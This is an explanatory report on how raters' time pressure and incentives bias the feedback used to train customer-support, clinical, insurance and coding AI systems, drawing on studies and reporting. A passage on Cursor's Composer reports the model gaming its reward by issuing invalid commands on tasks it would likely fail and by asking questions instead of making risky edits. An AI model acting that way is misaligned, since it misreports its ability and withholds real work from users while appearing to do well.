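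The CFPB alleged that Navient steered borrowers in long-term hardship into forbearance, in some cases without mentioning the other option. Between January 2010 and March 2015, Navient gave more than 1.5 million borrowers two or more consecutive forbearances totalling a year or longer, and added nearly $4 billion of unpaid interest to their balances.

These were allegations, not findings, as the CFPB said when it announced the suit. Navient argued in a 2019 court filing that the CFPB could not show a genuine dispute over whether the company had told borrowers about income-driven plans. The case ended in 2024 with a proposed order that banned Navient from servicing federal student loans directly and required $100 million for borrowers. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra on the Navient Enforcement Action*, Chopra said that forbearance had let the company "process more calls in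 less time". Each short call also saved the company money, so the case does not show how much of the steering came from how it paid its staff.

A forbearance call could score well on all three measures. It is short, it solves the problem the borrower called about, and a relieved borrower may well give a good rating. The extra interest appears months later. An assistant trained on such calls would probably learn to suggest forbearance, since nothing in the records would count against it.

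How easily staff can inflate a resolution rate depends on who decides that a problem is solved, and when. If the firm counts silence as success, a customer who gives up is recorded the same way as one who got help. If it counts repeat contacts, it has to choose a period. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba checks whether customers return with the same issue within three days, which misses a fault that comes back on the fourth. A support agent can also transfer a difficult customer to another team, which ends her part of the conversation and may put any later failure on a colleague's record. The way firms calculate the figures makes this possible, but there is little good evidence on how often it happens.

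Customers who answer surveys usually do so straight after the conversation, when they know whether the support agent was polite but not always whether the solution will last. Most customers don't answer. At Alibaba, customers rated about 15% of chats.

### From a suggestion to the next version

Cisco's guide for support agents explains how they use the answers its call-centre software suggests. In a chat, the software shows the customer's latest question with a proposed answer. The support agent can open the source, copy the answer, edit it, or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On a phone call, she puts the answer into her own words, so there is no copy to record. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an assistant for text chats whose developer dealt with a similar gap by counting a suggestion as followed if the support agent copied it or typed something very similar.

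For the customer whose internet connection keeps dropping, the assistant suggests reply B, restarting the router. The support agent sends it with one click, the connection comes back and the chat ends. The log now contains the customer's question, the suggestion, the agent's acceptance and a short handling time. It may also mark the problem as resolved. The developer adds the chat to the training data as an example of a good reply, and the retrained assistant suggests restarting the router a little more often. More support agents then see the suggestion and can accept it.

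Whether this loop keeps increasing the share of B depends on which suggestions the developer keeps for training. For example, the assistant might start by suggesting B and the thorough reply A equally often, with support agents accepting B 60% of the time and A 40% of the time. If the developer trains each new version only on accepted suggestions, the odds of B rise by half in each round. B makes up 60% of suggestions after one round, 77% after three and 88% after five, although the support agents' preferences have not changed.

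Suppose the developer also keeps the replies that support agents write when they reject a suggestion, and that agents who reject B write A and agents who reject A write B. Then 60% of the replies customers receive are B, whatever the assistant suggests. An assistant trained on all of these replies settles at suggesting B 60% of the time. If some agents send whatever the assistant suggests, it still reaches 60%, but more slowly.

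The numbers are invented, and real training is more complicated, but the two cases show different problems. Training on acceptances alone exaggerates the support agents' preference, while training on everything they send reproduces it accurately, including any part that comes from time pressure.

### An assistant trained on resolution and speed

In the best-studied case, a measure of speed went directly into the training data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied a large US software company that introduced an assistant for its chat support staff, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Most of the staff worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small US businesses. They earned an hourly wage plus bonuses, usually for chats per hour and resolution rate. The researchers had no pay records, but managers said the bonuses made up 20 to 40% of typical take-home pay.

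The assistant used a version of GPT, OpenAI's family of language models. The assistant's developer fine-tuned the model on past conversations labelled with outcomes, such as whether the support agent had solved the problem and how long it had taken, and with whether the software company considered the agent a "top" performer. The developer then trained the model further, in a process similar to RLHF, to favour replies that expressed empathy and offered suitable technical documents, and to avoid unprofessional language.

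The model could therefore learn from the speed measure even if no support agent made a hurried choice. The resolution label partly offset the emphasis on speed, because a quick chat that left the problem unsolved was not a full success.

The researchers had data on 5,172 support agents, of whom 1,636 received the assistant during the study. They estimated its effect by comparing agents who already had it with those who did not have it yet.

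| Measure | Average before | Change with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15%) |
| Length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Resolution rate | 82% | +1.3 points, not statistically significant |
| Net promoter score | 80 | −0.12 points, no meaningful change |

Problems resolved per hour is roughly chats per hour multiplied by the resolution rate, and nearly all of the gain came from handling more chats. The combined figure alone could hide a loss of quality. A support agent who handled 2.77 chats an hour instead of 2.4 could let her resolution rate fall from 82% to about 71% and still solve as many problems per hour as before. The separate figures show no such drop in the resolution rate on average.

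This assistant probably helped customers as well as the company. Agents solved customers' problems at least as often as before, and in less time. Customers had asked for a supervisor in about 6% of chats before the assistant arrived, and those requests fell by almost a quarter. The tone of customers' messages improved by half a standard deviation. The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour, and the quality of less skilled agents' work also improved. When technical faults took the assistant offline, agents who had used it for several months still worked faster than they had before they got it, so they seem to have learned something from it.

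The "top performer" flag may explain part of this success. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the best support agents often ask more questions before they settle on a diagnosis. That takes longer at first but avoids wasting time on the wrong problem. An assistant that learns from these agents could pass on this habit and make conversations shorter overall, whereas a crude speed target would discourage the early questions.

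The results were worse for the most skilled fifth of workers. They gained nothing in problems resolved per hour, and their resolution rate and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the suggestions may have distracted these workers or tempted them to send an adequate reply instead of working out a better one. Even so, they followed suggestions more and more often, as did everyone else.

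The developer kept training the assistant on top performers' conversations. As those agents copy more of the assistant's replies, the new training examples contain more of the assistant's own text and fewer new solutions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the assistant got worse during their study. Agents who joined later, and so started with a newer version, gained about as much in their first month as those who joined earlier. The researchers raise the decline in new solutions as a longer-term concern and suggest that companies might pay skilled agents for contributing to the training data.

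Quality data were also missing for some of the agents most likely to feel time pressure. The company outsourced part of the work, and its subcontractors did not consistently record the quality of their staff's chats. The researchers therefore had handling times for every agent but problems resolved per hour for only some. If the developer's training data had the same gaps, speed would have been the only outcome label for some conversations.

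The study compares people who had the assistant with people who did not, so it does not show how the handling-time labels affected the assistant. To isolate their effect, the developer would have had to train a second assistant without those labels and compare the two. The good average results are evidence against serious harm from this mixture of labels, but we can learn little from them about a system trained on speed without the resolution labels and the examples from top performers.

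The pressure on staff can also change after a company introduces the assistant. Managers told the researchers that companies commonly raise performance targets when too many people meet them. If the assistant saves 3.7 minutes per chat and the company then lowers the handling-time target by the same amount, support agents face the same pressure as before, with less time to reject a poor suggestion.

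### When customers are happier but call back as often

An experiment at Alibaba shows why a company's choice of outcome matters. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, in January and February 2024. The company gave 2,895 randomly selected agents, out of 5,940 recently hired support agents, an assistant that proposed a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send a proposal with one click, edit it or ignore it.

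Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of chats by 1.1%. The average customer rating rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and the share of dissatisfied customers fell by 1.2 percentage points. But customers came back with the same issue within three days just as often. On average, 38% of chats led to such a repeat contact, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

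A developer who trained on ratings would conclude that the assistant's suggestions were better than what support agents wrote alone, while one who trained on repeat contacts would find no difference. Ni and colleagues regard the higher ratings as a real benefit, since customers value a fast and attentive conversation. Repeat contacts are also an imperfect measure of whether a problem was solved, because some customers return to check on a refund that is already on its way, while others give up with their problem unsolved.

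Again, the best support agents did worse. Among the fifth with the highest ratings before the experiment, ratings fell and more customers returned within three days. Ni and colleagues attribute this to the way support agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once. The assistant led the top group to spend longer away from each conversation and reply more slowly, and more of their customers made contact again within ten minutes. These top agents had less than a year in the job, so highly experienced staff might respond differently.

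The logs from this experiment would have been an uneven source of feedback. On an average day, support agents sent a suggestion unchanged in about 22% of their chats and edited a suggestion in 7%. An edit is more informative than a click because it shows what the support agent thought was wrong. Over the four weeks, the unedited share rose while the edited share stayed about the same. Ni and colleagues think the unedited share rose because support agents became more familiar with the tool. It could also have risen because they gradually stopped checking the suggestions, and a log of clicks would not distinguish the two.

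### Four labels for every case

Airbnb asks its support agents for explicit judgements. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 40 agents labelled more than 5,000 cases while serving US customers. They worked by message and had hours to reply, so they were under less immediate pressure than agents on the phone. The system showed them two suggested replies to each customer's message and prompted them for four labels.

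| Label | What the support agent records | Median time | Consistency, labelled offline | Consistency, labelled on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which reply is better, and by how much | 1.30 minutes | 63.5% | 83.2% |
| Adoption | Whether she would use the reply, and why | 0.95 minutes | 72.1% | 77.5% |
| Relevance | Which of the retrieved documents were useful | 1.87 minutes | 43.6% | 92.3% |
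| Missing knowledge | What she needed that the system had not found | 1.63 minutes | Not measured | Not included in the comparison |

The offline labels came from Airbnb's previous method, in which people judged old conversations in spreadsheets and a labelling program. Retraining took three months under that method and weeks under the new one.

Zhao and colleagues call the percentages agreement scores. Human experts and a language model checked whether each label fitted what the support agent then wrote to the customer. A label counted as an error if, for example, the agent marked a policy document as irrelevant and then based her advice on it. High scores mean that agents acted on their stated judgements, which rules out much careless clicking, but not that the judgements were good for customers. An agent who prefers the quicker reply and sends it also scores well, even if another reply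 would have helped the customer more.

The reviewers also recorded an error when a support agent preferred one reply but sent the other. Some of these mismatches must be slips. But a support agent would also produce a mismatch if she sent the reply she thought was worse for the customer because it would end the case sooner. That mismatch would be some of the most useful evidence that her work targets had affected her choice. Airbnb's training process filters labels by their review scores, so it may remove that evidence along with the slips.

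The high figure for preferences may not be typical either. In a later test on about 2,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues compared labels made during a conversation with labels made after it. Preferences were about 67% consistent in both conditions, much closer to the figure for the old spreadsheets. Only the figure for missing knowledge clearly fell when labels were made later, from 76.5% to 63.9%, presumably because people forgot what they had looked up. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend recording missing knowledge at once and leaving the other labels until the customer has had a reply.

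Retraining on the new labels improved every published measure of the assistant. It found more of the relevant documents, its score for correct replies rose from 0.851 to 0.882, and its helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713. Labels collected offline raised the helpfulness score to 0.691, so about 40% of that gain came from collecting labels on the job. People comparing the old and new versions preferred the new one 60% of the time and the old one 33%.

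### What "helpful" meant

Airbnb defined the helpfulness score as the likelihood that in-house experts, such as customer support agents, would prefer a reply. It calculated the score by combining judgments from a language model trained on experts' preference labels and from GPT-4, which answered seven questions based on the company's criteria. Each model matched the experts' choices about 80% of the time.

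The trial used support agents' preferences to train the assistant, then tested it with a prediction of the same kind of preferences. Support agents know the company's policies and have seen many customers' problems, so their opinion is valuable. But if they shared a habit of preferring replies that closed cases quickly, the assistant would learn the habit and its helpfulness score would go up. The score did not include customers' views. Zhao and colleagues list customer satisfaction and time to resolution among the measures for future work.

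One of their smaller experiments shows that a preference can conflict with another aspect of quality. They trained versions of the reply-writing model on different selections of the labels, then measured helpfulness, as before, and citation correctness. Citation correctness is the number of documents cited by both the model and a person, divided by the number cited by either.

| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
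|---|---|---|
| None of the new preference labels (baseline) | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Pairs in which one reply was clearly better | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| The same, if the support agent also adopted the reply | 0.718 | 0.137 |

Training on clear preferences made the assistant's replies more attractive to support agents but its citations less accurate. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the support agent had also adopted the preferred reply, citation correctness rose above the baseline, but most of the gain in helpfulness disappeared.

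A likely reason is that the two labels measure different things. One of two poor replies can still be clearly better than the other, and a support agent can say so without checking its sources. Adopting a reply means sending it to a customer, so the agent has more reason to check it first. The Search Arena voters who rewarded irrelevant citations did not have this reason to check.

The adoption label can still reflect the support agent's own interests. Because she has to use the reply, her convenience could affect whether she adopts it more than it affects which of two texts she prefers. Airbnb's staff had hours to answer each message, so this may have had little effect on them. On a timed phone line, filtering by adoption might improve the citations but also favour replies that end the call. The experiment is a single comparison with modest differences, and citation correctness was low in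 all three versions, so it is better evidence that the labels differ than of how much they differ.

### An hour of labelling a day

Judging by Airbnb's figures, labelling probably took each support agent more than an hour a day. The four median times add up to 5.75 minutes per case, and each agent labelled about 11 cases a day, which gives roughly 63 minutes. That is probably too low, because a few cases took far longer than the median and that time also counts towards the working day. With averages that leave out the most extreme times, the total is 10 minutes per case, or 110 minutes a day.

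Zhao and colleagues report that these support agents were about as productive as coworkers who did no labelling. In an eight-hour day, an agent who spends 63 minutes labelling and still completes the usual amount of work has to do that work about 15% faster. If labelling takes 110 minutes, she has to work about 30% faster.

This may have harmless explanations. Reading two suggested replies is part of answering the customer, so some of the time spent labelling is also time spent on the customer. Staff may have labelled while waiting for customers to reply, and the suggestions may have saved them time. The recorded times could also include breaks when the labelling window was left open. But if these don't account for the difference, staff must have rushed either the customers or the labels.

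The consistency scores might not reveal such hurrying, since a rushed preference can still match a rushed reply. A company could prevent the hurrying by subtracting labelling time from the hours it uses to calculate productivity. Otherwise, each careful label lowers the support agent's measured productivity, and she has to choose between speed and care, like a crowdworker paid a fixed sum per task.

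The trial was too short to show how people would adapt. If 40 support agents each labelled 11 cases a day, they would label 5,000 cases in less than two and a half working weeks. Zhao and colleagues warn that longer use could increase workload and tire agents, and suggest rotating the labelling or giving agents breaks from it. For larger groups, they propose short optional labels that agents skip by default. This would reduce the burden, but the agents who answer might be those with the most time or the strongest opinions. Zhao and colleagues plan to correct for this statistically.

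### When approval becomes permission to act

Newer systems use support agents' feedback to decide when software can work without them. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes one in use at the company T-Tech. The system first learns from records of what support agents do on screen. It then suggests each next step, such as sending a message, transferring the customer or closing the chat, and the support agent accepts or corrects it.

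These decisions train a second model, called a critic, to estimate whether a step is right. When the critic is confident enough, the system takes the step by itself. T-Tech sets the required confidence so that support agents would accept, for example, at least 90% of the important steps the critic approves. The system therefore handles conversations that no support agent sees by a standard learned from agents' clicks during busy conversations.

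Support agents accepted 91.7% of suggestions to transfer a customer and 84.8% of suggestions to close a chat, but only 50.8% of suggested messages. Borovkov and colleagues point out that the wording of a message leaves more to disagree about. Transferring and closing are also the two steps that end a support agent's work on a conversation, so someone with a handling-time target would have a reason to accept them even when the customer needed more help. The acceptance rates fit both explanations, and a record of which customers returned would help tell them apart.

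From samples of 9,370 rejections over four days, the researchers also estimated that 37.2% of rejected suggestions reflected personal preference or optional steps rather than a mistake by the system. They conclude that the feedback is noisy. But if support agents regularly reject optional steps because the steps take time, the error is label bias, and the critic learns to block those steps. Whether blocking them causes harm depends on whether they benefited the customer.

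Corrections seem to be more useful than rejections alone. Adding 40,000 corrections to the records of ordinary work raised the system's accuracy on previously rejected cases from about 15% to 26%, with almost no loss on ordinary cases. Accuracy here means how often the system did what the support agent did.

In a controlled test with about 15,000 customers in each group, the system cut the time that support agents actively spent per customer by 39%, from 227 to 139 seconds. It handled 45% of sessions without human help. T-Tech also had support agents score how well the problems had been resolved, without knowing which system had handled them, and the scores showed no statistically significant difference between the systems. These agents had one less reason to favour a quick ending, because they were not trying to finish the conversations they scored, but they could still have shared their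 colleagues' idea of what a finished conversation looks like.

Published systems that learn from what later happens to customers are hard to find. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system that chooses whether to answer, ask for clarification or hand the customer to a person. Its developers use records of its past work to improve it. They evaluate the results of whole sessions as well as individual choices, but do not claim to cover all the later effects on the business. The resolution labels used to train the assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied are still the clearest case of training on something close to a customer outcome, though the company and its subcontractors decided what to record.

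Even a simple outcome can depend on how a company divides its records. T-Tech counts a session as automated if the time limit passes when only the customer's reply was outstanding. A later message from the customer counts as a new session. A customer who restarts her router, finds that it works and never replies counts as a success for the software. So does one who gives up partway through and returns the next day with the same fault, unless somebody links the two sessions.

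## Does the same problem arise with clinicians, claims reviewers and programmers?

Doctors, insurance staff and programmers also accept, change or reject what software proposes. A doctor sends a reply that a language model drafted, a case manager compares a patient's recovery with an algorithm's forecast, and a programmer presses a key to insert suggested code. Their employers measure different things than call centres do, and only some of their responses are known to be used to train models.

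### Drafted replies to patients

Many patients in the US write to their doctors through an online portal. According to *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, a primary care doctor typically spends an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or 36 seconds each. Some hospitals' record systems now offer a draft reply, which the doctor can send, edit or ignore.

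There is little evidence of formal speed targets for this work. *Probing Patient Messages Enhanced by Natural Language Processing* mentions that departments have to answer promptly to keep patient-satisfaction scores high, but this pressure falls on the department and is not a quota for each doctor. Doctors still have a reason to hurry because of the number of messages.

Biro and colleagues tested in 2025 whether doctors notice mistakes in such drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* summarises their simulation, in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies. Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination,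 a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. On average, they missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all of them. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unchanged. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

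Biro and colleagues did not compare hurried doctors with unhurried ones, so the study cannot show how many errors time pressure caused. They suggest that workload may have made the doctors less careful, and that people stop checking a tool that is usually right. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had no planted error, and if errors are rarer in real use, doctors may check even less.

A developer who counted "sent unedited" as approval would have recorded at least seven of the 20 doctors as approving the ketoacidosis reply. Edits would not have been a reliable warning either, because for every faulty draft, at least four doctors changed something but left the error in.

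Doctors also edit sound drafts for tone or length, so the label's usefulness depends on how often they send sound drafts unedited. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, and doctors send 40% of those unedited, roughly as in the simulation, along with 50% of the sound ones. About 4% of the unedited drafts would then contain a serious error, compared with 5% of all drafts, so the label would barely help distinguish safe replies from dangerous ones.

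Doctors' edits in real clinics look more informative. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 replies in which doctors tended to keep a draft's pleasantries and rewrite its substance. They spent more time reading and no less time replying. In July 2026, Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing Burden* reported a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which also found that drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. Like a support agent's edits, these corrections could help train a model, though they would leave in any errors the doctor overlooked.

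An unused draft is also hard to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare workers in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. A "thank you" from a patient may need no answer, so a worker may ignore the draft whatever its quality.

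Clinicians' feedback has been used as training data in research, where a team at Vanderbilt built models from their replies to patients. For systems in everyday use, *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes measures such as the number of changes to an AI draft as ways to study adoption, not as training data. Such figures can still affect what patients receive. In New York, use of the drafts rose from 12% to 20% after staff refined the system's instructions. If a hospital chose between sets of instructions by how often doctors used the drafts, those doctors would be raters even though nobody retrained the model.

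### A target for agreeing with the algorithm

In the best-documented case from health insurance, the employer measured how closely the outcome matched the software's forecast. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the medical news site STAT, investigated NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. NaviHealth manages rehabilitation for Medicare Advantage plans, which are privately run alternatives to Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65.

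NaviHealth's case managers, many of them nurses and therapists, enter a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities into a program called nH Predict. It compares the patient with similar people in a database of 6 million and forecasts how many days the patient will need in a nursing home. The case manager also gathers the medical records, then either argues for more time or recommends that the insurer stop paying. A physician reviewer makes the final decision.

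Internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained show that NaviHealth aimed in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast. For 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. The limit applied to all of a case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm allotted ten people a total of 100 days, they could stay no more than 101. Former staff said that missing the target could cost them their jobs. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. Another case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in one recent week, and said it was impossible to process everything correctly.

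Under a target like this, agreement with the forecast is almost no evidence that the forecast is right. Suppose the forecast suits the patient in 70% of cases (this figure and those below are invented).

| | No target | With a target |
|---|---|---|
| Staff agree when the forecast is right | 90% | 99.5% |
| Staff agree when the forecast is wrong | 30% | 97% |
| Agreement across all cases | 72% | 99% |
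| Forecasts that are right, among those staff agree with | 87.5% | 70.5% |
| Wrong forecasts that staff challenge | 70% | 3% |

Agreement raises the chance that the forecast is right from 70% to 87.5% without the target, but only to 70.5% with it. A developer who looked only at the agreement rate would think the algorithm had become much better, although the forecasts were the same. Objections would still be worth reading, but staff would raise them in about one case in 80 instead of more than one in four.

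Because NaviHealth's target covered the total, a case manager could give one patient days that another had not used. The length of a patient's stay might depend on who else was on the list. The 2023 total also included "short stays", in which a patient chose to recover at home or soon went back to hospital. A patient forecast to stay 17 days who returned to hospital after five would leave 12 days to spare, so a bad outcome for the patient could help the case manager meet the target.

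The physicians' decisions may not have been an independent check. When staff complained that one physician kept overruling their requests for more care, a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A NaviHealth manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read every document. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, mentions a lawsuit alleging that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, used software to deny claims in batches, at about one claim a second. If so, their signatures would not show that they had judged each claim.

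No published document shows that NaviHealth trained nH Predict on whether its staff agreed with it, but the tool could have learned from the resulting stays. NaviHealth said it had built the tool's database over many years from care providers' reports on the length and outcomes of care, and that the database included other Medicare Advantage members. The company would not give details.

If shortened stays enter the database, the forecasts can fall without any change in patients' health. For example, in a group where half the patients need 14 days and half need 20, the average is 17. If the insurer stops paying on day 17, the recorded stays are 14 and 17 days, with an average of 15.5. Using forecasts based on those records, the insurer would stop paying for the slower patients after 15.5 days, and the next round of forecasts would lower that to 14.75. The algorithm would look accurate each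 time, because few people would stay beyond the forecast.

The original patient records have a similar weakness. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that "length of stay is not some biological variable". Some earlier patients left because they could no longer pay, so an algorithm trained on their records treats the length of stay they could afford as the length they needed.

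A short stay is often good for the patient. Most people would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower, and some nursing homes used to keep patients longer than necessary because Medicare paid by the day. Several former employees found nH Predict useful for understanding what a patient might need, and blamed the problems on how managers applied it.

### The company's reply and the lawsuit

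UnitedHealth told STAT that NaviHealth did not use the tool to deny care or give staff incentives to do so. It said medical directors make every adverse decision using Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson said that the 1% target was one of several measures, and that supervisors did not apply it to individual patients or judge an employee by it alone. Optum, the UnitedHealth division that ran NaviHealth, told Ars Technica that the program is a guide to the help a patient may need (*UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care*, 2023).

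The families of two patients who had died sued in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that more than 90% of denials based on nH Predict are reversed when patients appeal, which is the source of the widely repeated "90% error rate". But according to Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, the complaint also puts the share of patients who appeal at about 0.2%. At those rates, about two of every 1,000 people with a denial would appeal, and both would probably win. Their results would tell us almost nothing about the other 998, who may have had weaker cases or been too ill to appeal.

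A judge dismissed several of the claims but let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts, because its plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*). The company does not have to produce the algorithm's source code, rules or data. The lawsuit may therefore reveal much about the pressure on staff without showing whether their decisions ever changed the forecasts.

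UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict decides coverage, and the order did not settle the question. In May, the same court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence in support of a class action. In August, the families were still opposing UnitedHealth's late attempt to add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

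### Code that a programmer accepts

Programmers' choices, by contrast, are openly used as training data. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next change, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) explain how Cursor trains the model on programmers' responses to its suggestions, using data from a system that handles more than 400 million requests a day.

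In their simplified example, the model earns 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, loses 0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The formula Cursor uses also accounts for the suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code. Training works best on responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version to users, collects their responses and updates it again. Each step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

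The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative to the old model, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). They benefited from fewer interruptions by suggestions they didn't want, and acceptance measures that benefit well.

Acceptance is a weaker guide to code quality. Suppose a short suggestion has a 60% chance of acceptance, and a longer one that also handles faulty input has a 40% chance because it takes more effort to read. Under the simplified formula, their expected rewards are 0.35 and 0.15, so training would favour the short suggestion even if the longer one would have prevented a crash.

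GitHub found something similar with Copilot, its code assistant. It originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says that focusing on this rate could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep. A newer model raised that count by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. An early version trained with reinforcement learning had the opposite fault, producing overlong suggestions padded with comments, until GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

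Neither company describes a quota for programmers or says how their employers judge them, so these accounts do not show what time pressure adds.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release an updated version as often as every five hours, after testing it for serious faults. In a trial comparing versions among users, the new version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and replies arrived 10.3% sooner.

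Cursor's model Composer learned two ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a faulty file read, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Cursor then began counting these commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of replies containing edits began to fall sharply, and Cursor changed the reward when its monitoring showed this.

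Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will complain. They write that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". Data from users did reveal both problems, but both showed up quickly in figures that Cursor was already watching, and a hidden defect may not.

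For example, a reminder service might have to send a message at the same time every day. The model suggests scheduling each message 24 hours after the last. A programmer accepts the line in November, the tests pass and the code stays in place. In March the clocks go forward, and every reminder arrives an hour late. By then the suggestion has counted as a success on every measure above, since the programmer accepted it, kept it and did not complain.

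A defect of this kind can take up other people's time before it reaches a customer. On many teams a colleague reviews new code before it goes into use, and a programmer who accepts more code without reading it closely leaves more for the reviewer to check. If the reviewer misses the defect, somebody may later have to find it and reverse the change. The reports on Tab, Composer and Copilot give no figures for later defects, reversed changes or reviewers' time, so it is unknown whether higher acceptance and retention reduced this work, added to it or left it unchanged.

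### How soon harm shows, and who hears of it

| Work | When harm can show | Whether it returns to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | Within hours for ketoacidosis or a blood clot; perhaps never for outdated vaccine advice | Often, if the patient contacts the same doctor again |
| Claims review | Within days of a patient going home | Seldom, except as an appeal |
| Code suggestions | Within minutes for code that does not run; after months for a hidden defect | Sometimes, if the same programmer maintains the code |

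The entries for doctors and programmers are inferred from how the work is organised, but for claims reviewers there is direct testimony. Gary Bent, who was recovering from brain surgery, went home in 2022 after NaviHealth's third attempt to end payment for his stay. His widow told STAT that he did not recognise her the next morning, and he then spent three weeks in hospital with bacterial meningitis. His case shows how quickly serious illness can follow a decision to stop paying, though it cannot show that a longer stay would have prevented the infection. Yet NaviHealth staff said they did not always find out what happened to patients who had left.

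Staff did hear about appeals, but the appeals counted against them. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that her appeals were too high and asking whether she had found out why patients were appealing. She had the impression that managers thought patients would have accepted the decision if it had been explained better. An appeal could have been evidence that the forecast was wrong, but a case manager in her position had more reason to prevent further appeals than to question the forecast.

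A programmer is more likely to learn of a mistake, but may learn of it too late to affect the label. Composer usually receives a user's response within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the programmer who accepted the reminder code in November has to repair it in March, Cursor could have released about 600 new versions of the model in between.

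## How can one tell whether labels reflect the rater's convenience?

Even if nobody ever connects the faulty reminder code with the keypress that accepted it, a developer can look for signs that the labels reflect the rater's convenience. This requires enough records of how the raters worked. The table lists the main tests, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | Data it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
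| Agreement between raters | Several raters' labels on the same comparisons | Nothing about a habit that all the raters share |
| Repeated, reworded or reversed items | Rater IDs and planted repeats | Random or careless choices, but not a steady preference for quick answers |
| One rater under different amounts of pressure | Rater IDs, timestamps, quotas and the handling time of each answer | Whether quick answers win more often as pressure rises, if nothing else changed |
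| Labels against later outcomes | A link from each label to what happened to the affected person | Whether the answers that raters preferred served that person |
| Random assignment of time pressure | The same comparisons, labelled under different deadlines | Whether the pressure itself changes the labels |

### Agreement and second looks

Hurried raters who all pick the quicker answer can agree with each other more than careful raters do. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that when people review an AI's suggestions, their agreement may overstate the quality of their work, because they have all seen the same suggestion.

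Low agreement does not prove carelessness either. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale. Their agreement on overall similarity was only 0.37 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Yet when raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the old one. The raters seem to have consistently applied their own differing standards.

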